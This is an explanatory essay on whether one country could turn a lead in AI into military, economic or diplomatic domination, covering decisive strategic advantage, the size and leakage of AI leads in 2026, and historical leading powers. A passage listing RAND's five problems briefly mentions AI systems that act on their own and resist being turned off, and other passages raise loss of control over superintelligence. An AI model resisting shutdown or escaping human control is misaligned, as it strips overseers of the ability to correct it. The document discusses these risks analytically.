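# How one country could use a lead in artificial intelligence to dominate others

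## What it would mean for one country to dominate the others through AI

A country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) might use its lead to gain military, economic or diplomatic control over other countries. This idea grew out of earlier speculation about intelligent machines. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so machines could keep improving until humans were far behind. Writers now call this an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether whoever first built such a machine could rule everyone else. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition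 in Emerging Technologies* (2024), written for Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for the most capable AI.

### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In practice, people blur the two. Jim Mitre's 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, described AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defined it as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is roughly what Adam Segal calls superintelligence in *The AI Balance of Power*. So two people can seem to disagree about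 whether AGI would let a country dominate the world when they mean different levels of capability by "AGI". Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "potentially unknowable". If they are right, a government might not be able to tell whether its rival had crossed it.

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Training GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, took about 25,000 specialised chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and the number for a leading model could reach the millions by 2030. Compute matters for national power because it also limits how many copies of a finished model can work at once. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. A country with the model but few chips would get the work of far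 fewer programmers. As of May 2025, by Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's clusters of such chips, and China had 15 percent.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a chapter-by-chapter reading of his book, defines this as a level of technological and other advantages enough for complete world domination. A project gains this advantage if the gap between its abilities and everyone else's grows big enough.

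A country that could destroy every rival would still not dominate them if it could not stop them from destroying it in return. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* makes this point and adds that the power needed to dominate changes over time, since weapons that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 would not be enough today.

A country can also have such an advantage without using it. The nearest historical case is the early Cold War, when the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Several American hawks, some of them senior officers, argued for striking before the Soviets caught up. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes President Eisenhower's objection to such a war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The United States did not try to dominate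 the world this way, and whether it could have is still debated.

If the leading country fully used a decisive advantage, it would create what Bostrom (2005) calls a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and who holds which territory. One country ruling the rest would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form some kind of singleton, and sees benefits in a good one, since it could end arms races that separate states cannot. The danger is that nothing would correct a bad one. When a state stagnates today,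 others overtake it, its people leave, and better-run neighbours show what else is possible. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last indefinitely.

"World domination" is hard to test for, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. The ability condition is an improvement because it names a concrete act. The political will condition is more debatable. It rules out weapons that a government would never use (the essay's example is an engineered disease that kills 99 percent of humanity), but it also makes the size of a country's advantage depend on guesses about its future leaders. Bostrom keeps ability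 and willingness separate, which seems better for judging what a lead in AI would make possible.

Not everyone accepts that AI could produce such a gap. In a guest note to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that a team with a billion-dollar budget could achieve the roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity it would need to outcompete everyone else. A large country would need a much smaller jump, because it already holds a sizeable share of the world's output and arms. But anyone who expects a country to gain a decisive advantage still faces Christiano's wider challenge of explaining why AI would behave differently from earlier technologies.

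### Hegemony, unipolarity, empire

International relations scholars have their own terms for powerful states, but none of them means what Bostrom means. Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which only one state is a great power of the first rank. The standard example is the United States after the Cold War. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) counts American primacy among the most salient features of the international system. The term describes only capabilities. According to a chapter in Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth's 2012 volume on unipolarity, calling the world unipolar neither praises American power nor accuses the United States of running a worldwide empire.

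A hegemon can use its leading position to shape the rules and choices of other states without ruling them, whereas an empire does rule them. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, identify empire by rule through intermediaries and distinctive bargains between the centre and its peripheries. Britain's arrangements with the Indian princes fit that description.

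The United States was the only superpower in the 1990s and 2000s and wrote many of the world's rules, but it fell far short of a decisive advantage. It could not stop North Korea, a poor and isolated state, from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The possible results of an AI lead therefore run along a scale:

| Outcome | A plain example | What other states can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greater influence | Dozens of governments run their hospitals and tax offices on the leader's AI, and pay more attention to its diplomats | Refuse, buy elsewhere or build their own |
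| Hegemony | The leader writes the rules for trade in chips and AI services, and most states follow because it pays | Break the rules at a price, arm themselves, form alliances |
| Ability to coerce every rival | The leader tells a nuclear-armed rival to close its largest data centres, and the rival does so | Wait for the lead to shrink, rebuild in secret |
| Permanent control | The leader inspects every large data centre on Earth and shuts any that could produce a competitor, with no end date | Nothing that would change who is in charge |

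The big jump is from the second row to the third. Strong states have often coerced weak ones, and an AI leader could presumably do the same without anything new in world politics. The third row requires coercing *every* rival, including those with nuclear weapons. The fourth row, which corresponds to a singleton, also requires that the dominance last.

Writers use "dominance" to mean different rows of the table, and sometimes switch between them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that belongs at the bottom of the table. In this doctrine, AI automates AI research, and a small lead becomes insurmountable. The leader uses its lead to develop new weapons, then uses or threatens to use them to shut down all other AI programmes permanently. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own superintelligence,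 which many researchers doubt.

One writer they quote is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of a widely read 2024 essay, predicts a century of military progress in less than a decade, with an advantage that would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. That world combines the strength of hegemony, the second row of the table, with the duration of the fourth row. The Trump administration's AI plan describes a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", which most plainly means dominance of a technology and need not involve control over anyone.

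In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei what exactly the leader would be ahead in, how big the gap would be, how long it would last, and by what steps a slightly better model would lead to military supremacy. These are fair questions for anyone in the debate, because evidence that AI will bring a country influence is easy to find but proves little about the lower rows of the table.

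### Who the leader might be

"A country leads in AI" can describe quite different arrangements. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) sketched several in *AI and Geopolitics*. In one, American companies lead and the US government buys what they make. In another, the US government takes control of chips, data centres, algorithms and talent, perhaps with a close ally such as the United Kingdom. In a third, Chinese companies and state laboratories make a surprise breakthrough. In a fourth, many governments and firms work in a consortium.

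Three possible leaders matter most for domination: a national government with its own project, a company project that a government has nationalised or backs, and a project that several allies share. The second is closest to the current situation. Segal reports that Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Any American lead therefore belongs to companies, which may not hand it over if the government asks. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, even though Anthropic's model was supporting American operations in Iran at the time. In China, by contrast, Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command.

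Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a coalition of democracies to lead in AI. A shared project could itself have a decisive advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a hypothetical "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that many European states run together, with a treaty that punishes any country that defects. The states in charge of the project would hold power over all the others without any fighting.

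In all of these cases, some states gain control over others. A faction that used AI to seize power inside its own country would pose a separate problem, but the two can occur together. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that wins an AI race might not remain stable at home.

### From a lead to lasting control

A country with a lead in AI must turn it into other forms of power before it can make foreign governments do anything. The four main candidates are superior conventional and cyber forces; a nuclear advantage, above all the power to take away a rival's second-strike capability (its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force); an economy that outproduces everyone else's; and control over supplies that others need, such as chips or AI services.

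The instruments then have to yield coercive leverage, the ability to make another state change its behaviour by threatening harm. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that fail once the other side knows about them, as a hidden route into a rival's networks might. Only the first kind gives a state coercive leverage, because the second can work in an attack but not as a threat.

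Finally, the country has to turn its leverage into control that lasts after the first shock, when rivals have had time to copy, hide and recover. The four instruments are alternatives, and one very effective instrument might be enough. Every other link is required, and a country whose lead fails at any of them ends up somewhere in the upper half of the table.

Other states can respond at every step. They can steal or copy the models, build up their own forces, ally against the leader, or sabotage and even attack its project before it matures. Their beliefs about the leader's advantage may matter as much as the advantage itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race.

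One way to divide the subject is into the five problems that Mitre listed with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND, and explained in testimony. The first is "wonder weapons". AGI might suddenly produce a decisive capability, such as a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot strike back. The second is "systemic shifts", which are slower changes in what wins wars, such as the balance between hiding and finding or between precision and mass. For these shifts, history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first, which seriously weakens the belief that the winner of the race takes everything. The other three problems are non-experts who learn to build dangerous weapons with AI's help, AI systems that act on their own and resist being turned off, and instability as states race and misread each other.

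Only the first two could let one state dominate the others. The third spreads power among small groups, and the fourth takes it away from all governments, including the leading state's. The fifth is about how everyone else reacts.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) instead asks how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI arrives. Stokes names five mechanisms: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, misalignment or loss of control over the AI, and downstream political effects. Unlike the RAND list, this one treats the economy as a separate category. It also includes persuasion, which people who think mainly about weapons tend to leave out. Stokes does not expect AGI to lead automatically to geopolitical dominance.

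Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more sceptical still. It grants that AGI might make smarter decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones, but argues that existing political and military realities limit the value of both. If so, states would have little reason to race in secret or to attack a rival's project early. It disagrees with Aschenbrenner mostly about whether a lead in AI would give a country usable instruments of power, since a country could be years ahead and still find that its wars depended on other things.

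## How large an AI lead could grow and how long it could last

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best AI model that anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best American model on the market. How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress is slow, the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's, but if progress is fast enough, the follower could be unable to catch up.

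### Months and multiples

A lead in time is how long ago the leader had a system as good as the follower's best system today. A lead in capability is how much more the leader's best system can do today than the follower's. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). A six-month lead gives the leader a factor of 1.4 when capability doubles once a year, and 64 when it doubles every month.

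| Capability doubles every | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The middle row is roughly where AI is now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an independent evaluator that rates models by the length of the jobs they can do, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 4.4 months behind. With these figures, the formula gives 1.74, so the best closed models can handle jobs about three quarters longer than the best open-weight models can.

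The formula assumes that both sides improve at the same steady rate and that the follower stays the same number of months behind. Mozilla's own figures contradict this, because they show the length of job that open models can do alone doubling every 3.9 months, which would close the gap within a year if both sides' rates held. The formula also assumes that job length tracks the abilities that matter, but a model that can work alone for twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at finding submarines.

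Still, simple arithmetic shows roughly how fast AI would have to improve for a short lead to produce a large advantage. The 10,000-fold jump that Paul Christiano thought a small team would need to outcompete the world is a little over 13 doublings. At one doubling every 5.5 months, that takes a lead of six years. With a four-month lead, capability would have to double every nine days. A large country could succeed with a smaller advantage, but even a hundredfold jump in four months requires a doubling every 18 days.

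### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The main reason to expect such speed is the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that this loop can involve software alone, or also better chips and faster chip production. They think the early stages are arguably already visible, because coding agents now do so much of AI engineering.

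An acceleration like this would widen the leader's advantage in capability even if the rival stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose the leader's next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and a rival follows the same path six months later. When the leader finishes the first doubling, it is twice as capable as the rival. About five months later, it is nearly nine times as capable, although the rival is still only six months behind. But if the leader then hits a ceiling, the rival reaches the same ceiling six months later and the gap closes, unless the leader has used that time to stop the rival.

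Whether each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling lets AI do twice as much research per month. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and progress accelerates. If it needs three times as much, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows even if AI does all the work.

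Nobody has measured the returns well enough to say whether they are diminishing fast enough to stop the loop. Even the present rate of progress is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some of these estimates by almost a factor of ten.

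Compute also limits how fast a lead can grow. Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips, so a laboratory that adds a million automated researchers without adding chips leaves each of them with little compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months, which is fast for construction but slow compared with a doubling every few weeks. Leading laboratories could still expand by using more of the existing chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. The US government might give its leading laboratories about three times as much compute by commandeering the rest of the country's chips, but it could do that only once.

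Experiments also take time. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs last three or four months. Automated researchers could learn a lot from smaller experiments or find ways to train faster. But as long as each new generation needs a run that long, monthly doublings must come from something other than new generations.

Some of the best evidence on how much chips matter comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates have typically been too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who also thinks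 efficiency gains are a very large part of the speed-up in AI research.

This supports the case for an explosion, because software can improve without waiting for new factories. But the support is limited, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The role of software also suggests that much of a lead consists of ideas, which a rival can copy more easily than a data centre.

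Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of 2,778 AI experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. This objection seems stronger against a sudden military or economic transformation than against very rapid progress in AI software, which needs little beyond data centres.

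### Signs of acceleration in 2026

If AI has started to speed up its own development, the doubling time should be falling. The most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's pretraining "loss", which measures how badly a language model predicts text in the first stage of its training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

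The cause of the jump matters more than its size. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a stock of spare compute all at once. If so, the jump is a one-off and implies little about future doubling times. This explanation seems at least as plausible as automated research, and Cotra and Denain's curve alone cannot show which is right.

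Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan points out that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Broader indices of capability also show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation for this discrepancy, covered in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

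Progress on benchmarks did speed up earlier. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), noticed that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Anthropic's later jump, which people tend to credit to coding agents, may have happened because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

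METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a high level of access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence, even with the redacted material available to them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, which would help. For now, a rival government reading the published record could reasonably conclude that progress has sped up, but not that an intelligence explosion has begun.

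### How a lead leaks

So far the lag *L* has been a fixed number, but a leader's discoveries reach its rivals in several ways, each of which shortens the lag.

The oldest is publication. Muon, a more efficient method for training neural networks, came out of an open contest to train a small model as fast as possible, and the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then used it in far larger models. The leading American companies have become much more guarded. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." OpenAI's Pachocki worried that even a chart of losses would show competitors where the company stood, but published it anyway for the sake of shared safety standards.

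Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the system, gives everyone a working copy that the developer cannot recall. The leader can decline to release its own. But the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so a government in Brazil or Nigeria can run a model close to the frontier without American permission. An American lead over China therefore does not guarantee a lead over everyone else.

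A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which developers call distillation. It needs only an account, or many accounts, with the leading company. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that American models' answers, smuggled American chips and American chips rented abroad kept Chinese companies close behind. In November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved to cut off all three. Parekh describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six, though it is too early to check that figure.

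Engineers who change employers also take secrets with them. They know which approaches failed, which can save a competitor months of wasted experiments. Spies can target the same knowledge or the model weights themselves. Stealing the weights eliminates the thief's lag on the day of the theft, but the lag returns if the thief cannot improve the model, and running it still takes chips. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief also gains research labor. Rendall and colleagues mention writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

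Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, replies that an automated project would leak far less, because copies of a model do not take jobs in Beijing or discuss their work at conferences. A small group of vetted people could supervise them. The project could also keep its best model for internal use, so rivals could not train on its answers. If Kokotajlo is right, Christiano's observation that technologies usually spread is a weaker guide to AI, because most of the ways they spread depend on people.

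Secrecy protects a lead well against publication, departing staff and distillation, but less well against theft, since almost everything worth stealing would sit in one set of files. It is also expensive, because a project without customers has to find the money for its chips elsewhere. The project also loses what it could have learned from customers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open ones by training directly on user feedback, an advantage that a fully secret project would give up.

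Rivals can also develop the same capabilities themselves. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that within five months the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, which also has strong abilities of this kind. The restricted release gave defenders a head start of only a few months. This case does not refute Kokotajlo, because the secrecy was mild and people still ran much of the research.

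### The gap at the end of 2026

Raschka's three-month figure comes from taking an open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark index and counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because there had been no better open-weight release in the meantime. At Mozilla's doubling rate, 93 days corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

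Epoch AI's index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in an earlier count. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

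The choice of benchmark can matter even more. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, matching GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. By the composite score of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, open models caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July and did not match GPT-4o until December. The lag behind GPT-4o was therefore about two months by the first measure and seven by the second.

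For military purposes, cyber capability is a better measure than a general index. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that they matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The tests differ, so this does not show that the gap has widened again.

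All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only a stand-in for comparing China with the United States. Chinese companies may have better models that they have not released. American companies certainly have unreleased models, and one of them appears in OpenAI's loss data. A government planning to use a lead would care about the gap between the best model in its own country's laboratories and the best in its rival's, and nobody outside those laboratories can measure it.

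The gap in compute is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power their equipment could draw, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the interval.

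One site is weak evidence about a whole country, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed this one. But China's position looks no better in total production of computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of American export controls. China has more room to grow in electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, describe a power boom that could help it narrow the gap.

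Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, twelve times the Horinger site, and at 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This helps explain how China's models can be months behind while its own chip industry is much further behind. It also leaves a large part of China's compute in other countries, where it might be vulnerable to American pressure.

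If the models stay this close, the larger American advantage may be how many copies the country's chips can run at once. A rival could not match that number by stealing the weights.

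## Technology and the rise of leading powers, from the Dutch Republic to the United States

Earlier leading powers held their technological advantages for decades, while the leads of today's AI companies last months. The Dutch Republic led the world in shipbuilding and sawmilling in the seventeenth century, Britain in steam power and cotton manufacturing in the nineteenth, and the United States in electricity and mass production in the twentieth. All three turned their lead into hegemony or something close to it, but none gained lasting control over the other great powers.

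### The Dutch Republic

In 1594 Cornelis Corneliszoon, a mill owner from the village of Uitgeest, built a windmill that drove saws and cut logs into planks about thirty times as fast as men with handsaws. By the early eighteenth century the Zaan district north of Amsterdam had more than 200 of these sawmills, and their cheap planks made ships cheaper to build. The typical Dutch cargo ship, the fluyt, had few guns and simple rigging, so about ten sailors could handle a vessel that an English owner would have crewed with thirty. Cheaper ships and smaller crews allowed Dutch shippers to charge less than almost all their competitors.

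The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated in *The World Economy* (2001) that the Dutch merchant fleet could carry 568,000 tons in 1670, more than the British, French and German fleets combined. The republic had only about two million people and, by his figures, produced about 1 percent of world output in 1700. Its income per head was about 70 percent higher than Britain's.

The Dutch could also borrow cheaply. By the 1650s the province of Holland paid about 4 percent on its debt, while the English government still paid 8 percent on its loan from the new Bank of England in 1694. Cheap credit let a small country hire more soldiers and build more warships than its population alone could have supported.

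War helped the republic at first. When Spain captured Antwerp in 1585, thousands of merchants and craftsmen moved north with their money and skills. Later wars favoured bigger states and weakened the republic. England barred Dutch ships from much of its trade in 1651 and captured more than a thousand of them in the war that followed, which gave English merchants a fleet of Dutch-built ships to use and copy. In 1672 France, England and two German prince-bishops attacked the republic together, and the Dutch had to flood their own farmland to stop the French army. The republic survived, but decades of war against Louis XIV left Holland spending most of its tax revenue on interest.

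Other countries also learned Dutch methods by sending people to study them. Peter the Great of Russia worked in a Dutch shipyard himself in 1697. The Dutch lead in shipping lasted roughly eighty years, from the 1590s to the 1670s, and Amsterdam's lead in finance lasted about a century longer. According to Maddison's figures, Britain's merchant fleet was more than twice the size of the Dutch one by 1780.

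### Britain

An Indian hand spinner in the eighteenth century needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, according to the historian Stanley Chapman. A worker with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule needed about 2,000 hours in 1780, and one with an automatic mule needed 135 hours in the 1820s. Steam engines let factory owners build away from rivers, and smelting with coke let ironmakers stop relying on scarce charcoal. British pig iron output rose about tenfold between 1788 and 1830.

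Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) describes Britain's position around 1860. With 2 percent of the world's people, it produced about half of the world's iron and coal and owned more than a third of its merchant ships. Its share of all manufacturing was lower, because people elsewhere still made most goods by hand. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated these shares in 1982, in percent of world manufacturing output:

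| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 32.8 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 29.8 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 6.2 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

Historians call the growing gap between industrial countries and the rest the "Great Divergence". The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the phrase and discusses how AI might affect countries' growth. The table shows that industry raised several countries at once. China lost almost all of its share between 1830 and 1913, but by the end of that period Britain was also losing ground to the United States and Germany.

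Parliament tried to stop the copying by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in a Derbyshire cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed for New York, and by the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, did much the same for what is now Belgium. Even so, large-scale copying took time, since a country needed mechanics, coal and capital as well as designs. Britain kept a clear industrial lead from the 1780s to the 1880s.

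Britain's wealth contributed more directly than its factories to victory in the wars against France between 1793 and 1815. The navy still fought with wooden sailing ships, but the government taxed and borrowed heavily, and gave its continental allies about £66 million in subsidies. After 1815 nobody could challenge Britain at sea, but it had far less influence over the armies of Europe. In 1864, near the height of its industrial lead, Britain did not intervene when Prussia and Austria took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark, even though its prime minister had suggested that Denmark would not have to fight alone.

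### The United States

In the early nineteenth century, American gun makers developed specialised machine tools that made nearly identical parts. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted the method. Before Henry Ford's factory in Michigan introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, workers there needed about twelve and a half hours to assemble a car chassis. A few months later, they needed about an hour and a half.

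Electricity spread more slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1929 they supplied about 80 percent. Owners had to redesign their buildings before they got the full benefit of the motors, because the old factories were laid out around one big steam engine and its belts.

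The United States passed Britain in manufacturing before 1900, but it had a small army and little wish to run the world's affairs, and it did not become the leading power until the Second World War. Two wars against Germany drained Britain, which had to borrow from the Americans, and turned American factories to military production. At the height of the second war, according to CNAS (2023), Allied factories produced more than 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers. By 1945 the United States probably made about half of the world's manufactured goods.

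American companies often sold their methods openly. Ford agreed in 1929 to help the Soviet Union build a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod, and Eiji Toyoda of Toyota spent weeks at Ford's main plant in 1950. The US government also helped Western Europe and Japan rebuild because it wanted strong allies against the Soviets. The American share of world output therefore fell after 1945, but the United States remained the leading power and, after 1991, the only superpower.

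### Why leaders rise and decline

George Modelski and William Thompson attribute these successions to "leading sectors", new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), they argue that a burst of innovation in one country brings it large profits for as long as others cannot match it. The country spends part of the profits on a navy, wins a long global war, and then shapes the rules of trade. A second burst of innovation follows, rivals copy it, and the lead fades. Each burst lasts about fifty or sixty years, and the whole cycle about a century. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner, who describes the economic part as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors."

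This theory implies that inventing first matters a great deal, so it appeals to people who see AI as a race. But Modelski and Thompson had only a few cycles to study, and they chose the leading sectors already knowing which countries had become dominant, which makes it hard to be confident that the next cycle would look the same.

Robert Gilpin puts more weight on costs. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argues that a dominant state has to pay for armies, allies and trade routes while its technology spreads to states that pay for none of these. Eventually the existing rules and borders no longer match the rising states' strength. Gilpin thought that a hegemonic war, a war over who leads the system, usually resolves this mismatch. Germany's challenge to Britain fits this account well, but the American challenge does not, since Britain gave way to the United States without a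 fight, partly because Germany was closer and more threatening. If Gilpin is right, an AI-driven surge in one country's power would make war more likely even if it fell far short of domination.

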